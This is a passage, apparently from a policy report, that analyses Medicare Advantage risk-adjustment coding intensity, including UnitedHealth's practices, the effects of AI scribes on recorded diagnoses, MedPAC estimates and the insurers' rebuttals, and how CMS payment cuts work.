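An insurer or health system can also send suspected diagnoses to the doctor who will see the patient. Software uses the list of suspected diagnoses and the appointment schedule to place a prompt in the patient's electronic record before or during the visit. Unlike a coder, the doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and order tests before deciding. If the doctor accepts the suggestion, the diagnosis goes onto the claim for the visit and reaches CMS by the ordinary route. In the data CMS receives, it looks the same as a diagnosis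 the doctor made without a prompt.

These prompts are older than the current wave of AI. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief*, a paper about AI note-writing tools, that hospitals have long used reminders in Epic, a widely used electronic record system, to get clinicians to add diagnoses for risk adjustment. Better prediction makes such reminders more relevant, but their design can also bias which diagnoses are recorded. If accepting a diagnosis takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, some busy doctors will accept diagnoses they would otherwise have left out.

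### Practice at UnitedHealth

The best public account of how an insurer combines these methods is *How UnitedHealth Group Puts the Risk in Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment*, which the majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee published on January 12, 2026. UnitedHealth is the largest MA insurer, with more than 8 million members. The staff drew on more than 50,000 pages that the company had given the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, including training materials, policies, software documentation and audit tools. They found that UnitedHealth captures more diagnoses than any other MA insurer and receives higher payments as a result, according to *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth's Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System*, from Grassley's office.

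Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth sends nurses to members' homes, employs coders to review charts a second time and pays outside doctors to assess patients for certain conditions. Many doctors also record diagnoses through workflows that the company controls. KFF Health News reports in *UnitedHealth's Extreme Tactics Upped Medicare Payouts, Senate Inquiry Finds* that the company also uses AI and other data mining to scan medical records for new diagnoses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Senate report dings UnitedHealth's MA risk adjustment policies*, other MA insurers buy UnitedHealth's insights into where they could capture more diagnoses, so methods that work at UnitedHealth can spread to its competitors.

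The most specific findings are about what UnitedHealth accepts as confirmation of a diagnosis. The company told doctors to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients on certain drugs without checking why the patients were taking them, the same mistake as in the example of the 100 patients. It also told doctors to diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease without a standard lung function test. For dementia, its training materials required only two of four signs: an abnormal result on a short cognitive test, disorientation, memory problems, and loss of independence in daily life. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screening test.

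UnitedHealth also told doctors to diagnose "physical dependence" in patients who took prescribed opioids as directed and would have withdrawal symptoms if they stopped suddenly, even if they had never had such symptoms. This let the company use codes that apply to moderate and severe opioid use disorder. The Senate staff also described a problem with the software, which could automatically fill in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence that a doctor had to replace if another diagnosis fit better. Since UnitedHealth told doctors to record anyone with a history of alcohol dependence as "in remission", an uncorrected mistake could stay in the patient's record permanently.

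None of these diagnostic rules requires AI, but a looser rule leads reviewers to confirm more of the diagnoses an AI tool suggests, which makes more chart reviews and home visits worth paying for. A model trained on those confirmations would then learn the looser definition.

The Senate staff relied mainly on guidance and internal documents. These are good evidence of what UnitedHealth told clinicians to do, but they can't establish how many members received a false diagnosis. According to Murphy's *Grassley Report of UnitedHealth Group takes aim at these 20 diagnoses*, the staff also conceded that coding can vary without upcoding, because doctors interpret symptoms differently and specialties define conditions differently. This is a weaker defense of UnitedHealth than it might be, because the practices the staff describe all tend to add diagnoses.

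UnitedHealth disputes the staff's characterization. It told Healthcare Dive that its programs comply with CMS requirements and that government audits have shown they meet regulatory standards. The company has since released a review, carried out for it by the consulting firm FTI, which found that medical records supported 97% of the diagnoses from its home-visit program (Becker's, *UnitedHealth: 97% of Medicare Advantage in-home diagnoses supported by medical records*).

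The 97% figure doesn't contradict the Senate staff. A company spokesperson told Payer Perspectives, for *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*, that FTI checked whether the submitted codes matched the conditions in the record and did no clinical review. The spokesperson added, correctly, that CMS does its own audits the same way. Neither check would catch a wrong dementia diagnosis that a nurse had recorded after finding two signs.

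The Becker's article *Senate finds UnitedHealth used 'aggressive strategies' in Medicare Advantage* reports that UnitedHealth's home-visit nurses tested members for peripheral artery disease with a device called QuantaFlo. A lawyer for the company told the Senate committee that it had stopped using the device after Medicare changed its rules.

### Drafting the note

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how one scribe, Abridge, works. A speech recognition model transcribes the audio, and a second system uses the transcript, earlier visit notes and existing diagnoses to draft a note with the patient's history, the examination and a plan. The doctor can edit the draft before signing it but can't edit the transcript.

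Some scribes also review a patient's chart history for potential diagnoses and suggest diagnosis codes after the visit, according to a market scan by ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department. These tools combine the prediction model, the chart search and the prompt in one product, and the doctor who signs the note is often the only person who checks the result.

Doctors and insurers profit from these notes in different ways. Under traditional Medicare, a fuller note can justify billing a visit at a higher level, which pays the doctor more. In MA, the added diagnoses raise the insurer's payment, and as Dai and colleagues explain, the doctor gains only if the insurer shares that money under their contract. Studies of doctors' billing therefore provide little evidence about risk scores, and most of the careful studies so far examine billing.

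The studies that do count diagnoses find large increases. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health, a Virginia health system where clinicians using Abridge recorded 14% more HCC diagnoses per visit, according to Abridge's own blog. They also cite Doshi and colleagues (2024), who found that average diagnoses per visit at Texas Oncology rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with an AI scribe, a 37% increase. In *Research and Whitepapers*, DeepScribe promotes a 16% increase in diagnoses as a selling point.

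These percentages don't measure increases in payment, because repeating a diagnosis at a later visit doesn't raise payment and many of the additional diagnoses at Texas Oncology may not have been in a category that does. They also don't measure whether the added diagnoses were correct or led to treatment.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design but measures billing. It covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco between January 2023 and April 2025, and compares changes in billing between the 698 doctors who adopted a scribe and those who didn't. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units per visit (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services) and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients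 a week, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed in ways the study missed. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research into whether the increase reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Aslim and colleagues find a much larger effect. They followed 1,868 physicians whose academic health network gave them access to Abridge at different times, and compared those who already had access with those still waiting. With access, a doctor saw five or six more patients a month, billed about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity, and produced about 35 more relative value units. Aslim and colleagues report the increase in units as 21%, but it is about 15% of the average they give for the period before access, 226.8 units.

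They argue that the extra high-level visits reflect care that doctors really delivered rather than more intensive coding. That may be right, but they don't test it, because they don't count diagnoses or compare the notes with an independent assessment of the patients. They also acknowledge that doctors may now be billing fully for visits they previously undercoded, in which case the increase in payment would still come from coding even though the care was real.

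A doctor's signature is a real safeguard only if the doctor checks the draft carefully. Doctors in this network kept roughly a quarter of the AI-drafted notes. They left 80% to 90% of the text in those notes unchanged, and they accepted more of it as they gained experience. This could mean that the drafts are good or that the doctors have become less careful.

A draft could also raise payment by stating a diagnosis with more certainty than the doctor did. Outpatient coding rules bar coders from submitting a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected", as HCC Buddy notes in *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026). In the earlier example plan, writing "heart failure" instead of "probable heart failure" is therefore worth at least $3,810 a year.

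*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes in 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedging words to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. Their most common substitution was changing "likely" to "possibly". This seems to suggest that the drafts were overconfident.

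But the rewritten passages were also longer, averaging 5.45 words compared with 3.8 before, and the number of hedging terms per 100 words barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0. The list of terms included everyday words such as "or" and "if", and it had 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty. Zhou and colleagues didn't track whether the edits changed any diagnosis code. Drafts may still overstate certainty in ways that affect payment, but this study is only weak evidence of that.

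In PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop of insurers, health systems and federal officials, insurers say they noticed more intensive coding as soon as providers switched on AI scribes. PHTI adds that the full effect isn't yet visible in claims data because of reporting delays. According to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million In Higher Inpatient Claims Costs*, an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers linked $663 million of hospital spending to AI coding tools. The analysis covers commercial insurance rather than Medicare, and the insurers behind it have an interest in blaming hospitals. Insurers have less reason to complain about intensive coding in MA, where more diagnoses bring them more money. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have begun a nationwide study of scribes and coding intensity,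 which may include the number of diagnoses per visit.

Recordings make it possible to check the signed note against what was said during the visit. Dai and colleagues suggest doing this in random audits, which could catch a diagnosis that never came up. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, and CMS audits payments years later.

### Adding codes without removing them

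An insurer could use any of these tools to withdraw codes as well as add them, since software that finds the passage supporting a diagnosis can also report that no such passage exists. It might not do so because of the review rule described earlier. Finding a missing code brings in $2,000, while finding a wrong one means giving back $2,000 on top of the cost of the review. Unless the insurer fears a penalty, searching for wrong codes loses money no matter how likely it is to find them.

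A search that only adds codes can cause overpayment even if every code it adds is correct. Suppose 200 members have a condition. Doctors' claims list 150 of them, miss the other 50 and wrongly list 50 members who do not have it. The two errors cancel out, so the insurer is paid for the right number of cases, 200. The insurer then searches the charts and adds all 50 missed cases, but leaves the 50 wrong ones in place. CMS now pays for 250 cases, and at $2,000 per case, the overpayment is $100,000.

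The law is supposed to make up for the missing incentive. An insurer that identifies an overpayment has 60 days to report and return it. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly keeps money owed to it. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance, so an insurer can't escape the duty simply by refusing to look. But the government has to prove what the insurer knew, which is harder if the insurer never searched for overpayments.

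The main test of this is a lawsuit that Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at UnitedHealth, filed in 2011 and the Justice Department later joined. Poehling alleged that the company used chart reviews and home visits to find codes to add but ignored, or failed to look for, evidently wrong codes that doctors had submitted. In March 2025, a court-appointed special master recommended ruling for UnitedHealth because the government had not produced enough evidence. Grassley's office still described the case as ongoing in January 2026.

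Other insurers have settled. Cigna agreed in September 2023 to pay $172.2 million over allegations that it submitted inaccurate codes and failed to withdraw them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Congress explores reforms in Medicare program at center of DOJ probe into UnitedHealth*. Grassley's letter to UnitedHealth, *Grassley Pushes for Answers on UnitedHealth Group's Medicare Advantage Billing Practices*, cites a December 2024 settlement in which Independent Health, an insurer in New York State, agreed to pay up to $98 million. The government alleged that Independent Health's subsidiary DxID searched patients' records for additional diagnoses, took a share of the extra payments and submitted codes that the records did not support.

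In January 2026, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations that Kaiser had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to their notes after visits, sometimes months later. Trilliant Health mentions the settlement in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The alleged conduct predated the recent language models and relied heavily on people.

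### The case for the tools

Dai and colleagues write that busy clinicians omit longstanding illnesses, understate how complex their decisions were and skip details that the coding rules require. More diagnoses after clinicians start using an AI scribe may therefore mean that the record is more accurate. A researcher named Oakes similarly argues in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that the systematic increase in coding suggests doctors were undercoding before, perhaps partly because they feared the False Claims Act. This is plausible, but the increase would look the same in billing data if the earlier level had been right and the new one were too high.

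A better argument is that some of the people these searches find are ill and untreated. UnitedHealth says its home visits last 45 to 60 minutes and help identify and arrange needed care for the vast majority of the members its clinicians see, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers receiving billions in questionable payments*. A long home visit could easily turn up a problem that a short office appointment missed. But the company's statement includes no figures on how many members started treatment because of a visit or whether their health improved.

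The tools could also make records more accurate by catching errors, and some evidence suggests they can. According to Aslim and colleagues, Abridge runs a separate model that checks each draft for statements the transcript doesn't support. In the company's own tests, that model caught 97% of such statements, compared with 82% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It would not catch a wrong diagnosis that the doctor said aloud, because the transcript would support it. A similar check could compare an insurer's submitted codes with its members' charts.

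Some diagnoses appear only in a chart review or a home assessment, with no sign of treatment. In his letter to UnitedHealth, Grassley cited the government's inspector general, who has warned that either such a diagnosis is wrong and the payment improper, or the patient is ill and isn't getting care. The condition could also be mild and need no treatment, in which case the payment is probably too high. Grassley asked the company how it confirms these diagnoses with the member's own doctor and how it makes sure that treatment follows. An insurer whose searches help patients should be able to answer with data, since it pays the claims for any later care.

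## How far recorded illness has moved from patients' health

Nobody can be in MA and traditional Medicare at the same time, so researchers have to estimate what an MA member's risk score would have been in traditional Medicare. Their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the health of people who choose MA. Nearly all of them find that the same person would be recorded as sicker in MA. This difference between the two programs' records doesn't show how far the records are from patients' actual health, which only a few studies examine.

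### Comparing people of the same age, sex and income

MedPAC compares average risk scores in the two programs after allowing for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. It assumes that large groups of people who match on those four things are about equally ill. To make the allowance, it builds a second risk model that uses only these characteristics, so insurers can't raise the resulting scores by finding more diagnoses. It then calculates

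coding intensity = (MA risk score ÷ traditional Medicare risk score) ÷ (MA demographic score ÷ traditional Medicare demographic score)

If MA members were older and poorer, they would score higher on both measures, and dividing one by the other would cancel out that effect. MedPAC attributes whatever difference remains to coding.

The table shows average risk scores for 2024. It leaves out people new to Medicare, whose scores don't depend on diagnoses, and people with kidney failure, whose scores come from separate models.

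| Group | MA | Traditional Medicare | Difference | Share of these MA members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Medicaid | 1.067 | 0.950 | 12% | 76.8% |
| Partial Medicaid benefits | 1.363 | 1.078 | 26% | 8.1% |
| Full Medicaid benefits | 1.645 | 1.342 | 23% | 14.2% |
| Living in an institution | 2.436 | 2.203 | 11% | 1.0% |
| All four, in MA's proportions | 1.186 | 1.028 | 15% | 100% |

The demographic scores are almost identical (1.004 in MA and 1.005 in traditional Medicare), so adjusting for them barely changes estimated coding intensity, which comes to 15.4%. Including new members, who are counted as having no coding intensity, lowers the estimate to 14.7%. The 5.9% cut to MA scores reduces it to 7.9% (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079). Including people with kidney failure brings the overall estimate for 2024, before the cut, to about 14%.

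The assumption of equal health is the weak point. If people with heart failure preferred MA for some reason unrelated to age or income, MedPAC would wrongly attribute their diagnoses to coding practices.

### Comparing counties as MA grows

Geruso and Layton avoid that assumption by averaging the scores of everyone in a county, whichever program they are in. Suppose 10% of a county's Medicare population moves to MA. If both programs recorded diagnoses the same way, the county's average score would not change, even if the people who moved were unusually healthy, because the county still contains the same people. If MA raises the score of everyone who moves by 6%, the county's average rises by about 0.6%. Geruso and Layton can therefore measure how much MA adds to scores by comparing growth in MA enrollment with growth in the average score.

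Coding in Medicare Advantage (MA) affects risk scores a year later, because each year's scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses. According to MedPAC's summary, Geruso and Layton found that scores grew about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined MA, and about 2% faster in the second. In the version they published in 2020, they estimated that MA scores were 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

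This design would overstate the effect of coding if MA happened to grow fastest in counties where people were getting sicker anyway. MedPAC's method risks a different error, so it is reassuring that both methods find a substantial gap.

MedPAC reviews several newer studies that use other methods. Jacobs and Layton (2025) followed people who switched from traditional Medicare to MA and estimated coding intensity at 18.6% in 2021. Kronick and colleagues (2025) applied the demographic method to scores calculated from encounter records and estimated 17.4% for the same year, up from 10.1% in 2016. An older study used prescriptions to control for health and found that MA scores grew about one percentage point a year faster than traditional Medicare's from 2008 to 2015. MedPAC notes that the overall estimates published in the past year are all slightly higher than its own.

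### How much of the $76 billion is coding

For 2026, MedPAC projects that MA scores will be about 10% higher than the same people's scores would be in traditional Medicare. The difference was 17% in 2023 and has fallen mainly because CMS changed the payment formula. CMS also cuts MA scores by 5.9%, which removes more than half of the 10% difference but leaves scores about 4% too high, costing Medicare about $22 billion. Removing the whole difference on average would require a 9.3% cut.

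MedPAC's much larger headline estimate is that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on MA members in 2026 than it would if they were all in traditional Medicare. Most of that, $57 billion, comes from favorable selection, meaning that MA attracts people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

Favorable selection requires no extra coding. Suppose two people have identical diagnoses, and CMS would pay a plan $10,000 a year for each. In traditional Medicare, one costs $7,000 and the other $13,000, so the prediction is right on average. If only the first joins MA, CMS pays $10,000 for someone who would have cost $7,000. This might happen partly because some people tend to use less care than others who are just as ill, and they may mind a plan's restrictions on doctors less.

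MedPAC estimates selection mainly from people who switched to MA, because their earlier spending is on record. It found that MA members in 2023 would have cost traditional Medicare 91% of what their scores predicted, which makes payments about 10% too high (1 ÷ 0.91 = 1.10). The least certain step is applying results from switchers to people who joined MA as soon as they became eligible. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* criticizes this step because differences in age or death rates between the two groups could change the estimate substantially.

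MedPAC estimates that without selection or coding, MA would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. Adding $57 billion for selection and $22 billion for coding brings the total to $76 billion above traditional Medicare. Most of that would remain if every insurer coded exactly as doctors in traditional Medicare do, though critics of MA sometimes quote the full amount as the cost of upcoding. Some of the total pays for members' extra benefits, so it doesn't measure insurers' profits either.

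### Which illnesses look more common in MA

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation*, Johnson (2026) looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to the coding gap under the old formula. For those conditions, 29 diagnosis codes that still count toward payment made up 52% of the difference in coding rates. Diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity still contribute most to the gap.

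Checking whether MA members really have more of these illnesses requires evidence other than the codes. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used laboratory results and medical records and adjusted for age and sex. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in MA than in traditional Medicare. Yet in the diagnoses that plans report, Kronick and colleagues found obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often than in traditional Medicare.

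Together, these two results make it unlikely that MA's rates for these conditions are higher because its members are sicker. The results come from different samples, so subtracting one from the other would give a falsely precise figure. They also don't show which program has the better records, and much of MA's extra coding of obesity may be accurate.

The evidence on diabetes is less clear. Oseran and colleagues found that it really was more common in MA. But MedPAC had earlier found that MA plans record diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare does, and diabetes without complications less often. Some of the difference may therefore be in the severity that plans record.

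### The spread between insurers

Coding levels vary widely around the average. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 the ten largest MA organizations ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's coding level to about 20% above it. Among organizations of all sizes, eight averaged more than 20% above it. Sixteen percent of members were in organizations that coded so lightly that they lost more from the across-the-board cut than they gained from coding.

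In *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025) estimate how much revenue each of 193 insurers gained from coding differences. They estimate that these differences raised the average MA risk score by 0.19 in 2021 and brought insurers $33 billion in extra revenue. UnitedHealth received $13.9 billion of it, or 42%. The company covers roughly a quarter of MA members today, so its size explains only part of that share.

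*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (Curto, Politzer and colleagues, 2025) uses death rates to separate coding from illness. If a plan's members have high risk scores but don't die any more often than people with lower scores, the plan has probably coded them more intensively. A plan whose care kept people alive longer would also appear to code more intensively, so the method can't fully separate the two. Using data from 2014, the paper found that coding inflated scores by 8.4% on average. The figure ranged from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers, and from 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest contracts. Plans that were large, long established, highly rated or owned by health care providers tended to code more.

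Differences in coding also affect which plans attract members. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a September MedPAC presentation (Johnson 2026), gives the example of two plans with the same members and the same bid in a county with a benchmark of $1,000 a month. The first plan has an average risk score of 1.035 and receives a rebate of $88 per member. The second codes more intensively, so its score is 1.085 and its rebate is $120. It can spend the extra $32 a month, about as much as a plan gains from a 5% quality bonus, on dental care or lower copayments. The first plan may have to charge a premium to match those benefits, or it may lose members.

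Johnson also examined how well risk scores account for differences in plans' bids, the amounts plans say they need to cover their members. After he divided each plan's bid by its average risk score and adjusted for local spending, the bid at the 90th percentile was still 40% higher than the bid at the 10th. A plan that codes heavily would look cheap on this measure because its bid is divided by a larger score. But so would a plan that was efficient, took less profit or had attracted members who were healthier than their scores suggest. Johnson calls the analysis preliminary, and it can't show how much of the 40% is due to coding.

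### Diagnoses that appear nowhere else

If a condition costs money to treat, some record of treatment should exist. MedPAC therefore searched 2022 encounter records for conditions that raised payment but appeared only in an HRA or only in a chart review.

| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a paying condition found this way | 7.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Paying conditions found | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
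| Conditions with no other record that year | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Members with such a condition | 3.5 million | 5.8 million |
| Payments for those conditions in 2023 | $15 billion | $24 billion |

Each of these otherwise unrecorded conditions was worth about $2,600. The two counts overlap and together account for about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to MA plans in 2023. MedPAC concludes that HRAs and chart reviews produced about half of that year's coding intensity. Only about a fifth of the HRA money came from home visits, which get most of the bad publicity. The rest came from assessments during annual wellness visits or the introductory visit for new beneficiaries.

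This is the pattern that the government's inspector general has warned about. It is the closest thing in the payment data to a diagnosis code with no illness behind it, but it can have innocent explanations. A doctor may have treated the condition and left it off the claim. The insurer may never have sent CMS a record of the visit, or the visit may have produced more diagnoses than the form had room for. MedPAC has complained that encounter records are incomplete. A patient with a stable condition might also only refill a prescription for a year. Most of the $34 billion paid for diagnoses that traditional Medicare would not have counted, but given these explanations, it would be wrong to call all of it payment for false diagnoses.

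A working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), also in MedPAC's review, provides stronger evidence that codes can rise without a change in health. They tracked patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice, a type of business that often earns more when its patients' risk scores rise. The risk scores of the doctor's MA patients had risen by 25% after two years and by 35% after five. The patients used no more care than before, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise. Newly found disease should usually lead to new prescriptions, even if good primary care hid its cost by keeping people out of the hospital.

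### What the insurers' side disputes

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues mainly from CMS's own behavior. Its *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) points out that CMS studies coding differences every year and could have made a larger cut for 2026, but kept the 5.9% minimum and called it sufficient. At the time, MedPAC estimated coding intensity at about 16%.

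In March 2026, the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for MA, cited a paper by CMS officials that put the remaining effect of coding at 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's 10% (Buck 2026, *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*). If both estimates measured the same thing, one of them would be badly wrong.

*Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that the CMS officials used 2022 data to calculate what the gap would have been under the new payment formula, assuming insurers didn't react to it. The 10% figure is for the old formula, which CMS actually used in 2022. KFF and *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Lieberman and Ginsburg, USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) both note that the officials' results agree with MedPAC's once the formula and the year are the same. Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC and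 not a neutral party, but he is right on this point.

The remaining difference, between under 2% for 2022 and MedPAC's 4% for 2026, is about what four years of growth would produce. MedPAC most recently estimated that coding intensity grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, which would raise 1.5–2% in 2022 to 4.3–4.8% in 2026.

This also weakens AHIP's argument. If the officials' estimate is right, MA scores were still 10% too high in 2022 after the minimum cut. Under the new formula, the minimum cut comes much closer to removing the excess, so CMS's position is easier to defend.

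The critics are right to question MedPAC's forecasts. In March 2025, MedPAC projected coding intensity of 16% for that year, and in March 2026 it lowered the figure to 12%. The new formula had reduced scores more than it expected, and growth had slowed. The four-point error is as large as the amount in dispute for 2026.

Buck also cites a Healthcare Leadership Council report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of MA overpayments in 2024, with no change in the program. That is a fair reason to be cautious about any single number. But after MedPAC added more information about members to its older coding method, the old and new methods produced substantially similar coding estimates for 2007 to 2021.

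The most serious objection is that MA members are sicker than their age and income suggest, and Johnson lists this as a limitation of the method. MedPAC tested it by adding race and the original reason a person qualified for Medicare. No estimate changed by more than one percentage point, and the largest change, from adding race, raised the estimate of coding intensity. This test can't rule out differences in health that demographic variables miss. The laboratory results and the studies of switchers are better evidence against the objection because they don't use demographics as a proxy for health.

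### How recording habits distort the comparison

Insurers also argue, correctly, that traditional Medicare records too little illness, and MedPAC agrees. Some of the measured gap therefore consists of diagnoses missing from traditional Medicare. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) proposes a way to allow for them.

Enache and Rose start with long-lasting conditions that should be recorded every year. If 100 people in traditional Medicare have such a condition on record one year and only 95 of them do the next, then 5% of the diagnoses are probably missing. They average this share over several conditions and add it to traditional Medicare's rate of new diagnoses before comparing the programs. Suppose that by some date MA plans have newly recorded a condition in 12% of their members and traditional Medicare in 6%.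 Adding the missing 5 points raises traditional Medicare's rate to 11% and shrinks the gap from six points to one. Five of the six points that looked like aggressive coding would then be due to poor record-keeping in traditional Medicare.

Enache and Rose also account for when each diagnosis appears. In a hypothetical example, both programs have recorded a new condition in 8% of people by the end of the year, but MA reached 4% by March and 8% by September, while traditional Medicare had reached only 1% and 4%. An annual count would show no difference. They plot the cumulative share of people with the diagnosis recorded and measure the area under each program's curve, which is larger for MA, so they could spot a new coding campaign before the annual totals diverge.

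The researchers had to test their method on simulated data because no dataset labels individual Medicare diagnoses as upcoded. They started with older Americans' own reports of their health, removed some diagnoses to imitate traditional Medicare, and added false ones to imitate upcoding. Their estimates recovered the differences they had built in, and missing diagnoses had little effect on those estimates. A measure similar to MedPAC's was more sensitive to missing diagnoses, but it was only a rough imitation because the simulated data had no payment coefficients or demographic variables. The test therefore can't show how far off MedPAC's real estimate is. The correction also assumes that doctors forget to re-record old conditions about as often as they fail to record new ones, which may not be true.

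Anyone trying to find false diagnoses has to correct for the missing ones, or they will mistake insurers' thorough coding for false diagnoses. Estimates of overpayment should not include this correction. CMS calculates its coefficients from the same incomplete records, so it overpays for thorough coding even when every diagnosis is true, and the correction would leave that overpayment out of the estimate.

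MedPAC's 10% is a reasonable estimate of how far MA's records have moved away from traditional Medicare's, and of what that costs. It doesn't measure how many diagnoses are false, and nobody has a good national figure for that.

### How much of this is due to AI

In 2010, long before today's AI, CMS began cutting MA risk scores to offset coding intensity. MedPAC estimates that the coding intensity remaining after the cut grew from 2% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. Payments in 2023 depended on diagnoses from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so language models can explain very little of the increase.

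Older machine learning may explain more of the gap between recorded illness and patients' health. MedPAC cites documents from 2020 as evidence that some insurers and vendors were already using AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in revenue. But insurers were also buying medical practices, paying doctors to confirm diagnoses and giving medical groups a share of their revenue, and each would raise risk scores without any AI.

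None of the studies above isolates the effect of software. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, write that insurers have used AI to maximize diagnoses and will continue to, and that companies now sell AI tools designed for the new formula. This is evidence of demand for the tools, but they don't measure what the tools add. The studies of AI scribes come closer to isolating the effect of software, but they mostly measure billing.

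AI accounts for only part of the $34 billion from HRAs and chart reviews, since insurers would still do many of them without it. In the earlier example of 100,000 charts, the software contributed only 400 of the 2,000 diagnoses, the ones added because reviews were cheaper. To estimate AI's share of the $34 billion, a researcher would have to know what each insurer would have found with its previous methods.

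Meyers and colleagues' study of corporate practices suggests a way to measure how a tool affects patients' scores. Because insurers and clinics switch on a tool at different dates, a researcher could compare the change in their patients' scores with the change among patients whose insurers or clinics hadn't yet adopted it. The researcher would also need lab results, prescriptions or deaths to check whether the patients' health had changed, and would have to count the codes that insurers withdrew as well as the ones they added.

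The effect of AI tools on recorded diagnoses is hard to measure, mainly because CMS's records don't show whether software suggested a diagnosis, and insurers have little reason to publish when they adopted which tool. The new payment formula also took effect between 2024 and 2026, just as AI scribes were spreading, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix their effects.

Insurers could answer the question much more easily. Members just above and just below an insurer's cutoff for a review should be almost equally ill, but only those above it get reviewed. Comparing the two groups' later diagnoses and treatment would show what a review adds for people near the cutoff. An insurer could find out what the *software* adds by using its old selection method for a random group of members and the new one for everyone else. An insurer that believed its tools were finding untreated disease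 would have a good reason to run this experiment.

The growth rate of coding intensity is the best evidence so far of how much language models have contributed. Under the old formula, coding intensity grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year from 2019 to 2023, then by 0.7 points from 2023 to 2024, when it reached 18%. Even if language models caused all of the 2024 increase, they would account for less than a twentieth of the gap, unless coding would otherwise have fallen. But the 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, when few doctors had an AI scribe, and MedPAC's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections from those scores.

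## What happens when the payment formula changes

When recorded diagnoses become a less accurate measure of patients' need for care, CMS can change how much it pays for a diagnosis or which diagnoses count. It has cut all MA risk scores by a fixed percentage, repriced or dropped the diagnoses that insurers inflate most easily, and decided to close one route for submitting diagnoses. Insurers continue to look for diagnoses that raise their payments after each change, so a projection that assumes they will code as before is usually too optimistic about the effect of a change.

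### An equal cut for unequal coders

The coding pattern adjustment lowers every MA risk score by 5.9%. Suppose two plans of equal size enroll people who would have an average risk score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare, and the base rate is $12,000. Plan A records what doctors in traditional Medicare would record. Plan B searches for more diagnoses and raises its average score by 15%.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
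|---|---|---|
| Correct payment per member | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Recorded risk score | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Payment without a cut | $12,000 | $13,800 |
| Payment after the 5.9% cut | $11,292 | $12,986 |
| Payment after a 7% cut | $11,163 | $12,837 |

With the 5.9% cut, the average payment is only $139 too high, but Plan A gets $708 too little and Plan B gets $986 too much. A 7% cut would make the average correct but underpay Plan A even more.

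Plan B's advantage over Plan A falls only slightly, from $1,800 to $1,694, so Plan B still gains if its searches cost less than $1,694. Plan A can make up its shortfall only by searching too. If it caught up with Plan B, CMS would have to cut payments by 13% to get the average right, and a third plan that still coded like traditional Medicare would then receive $10,435 for $12,000 of care.

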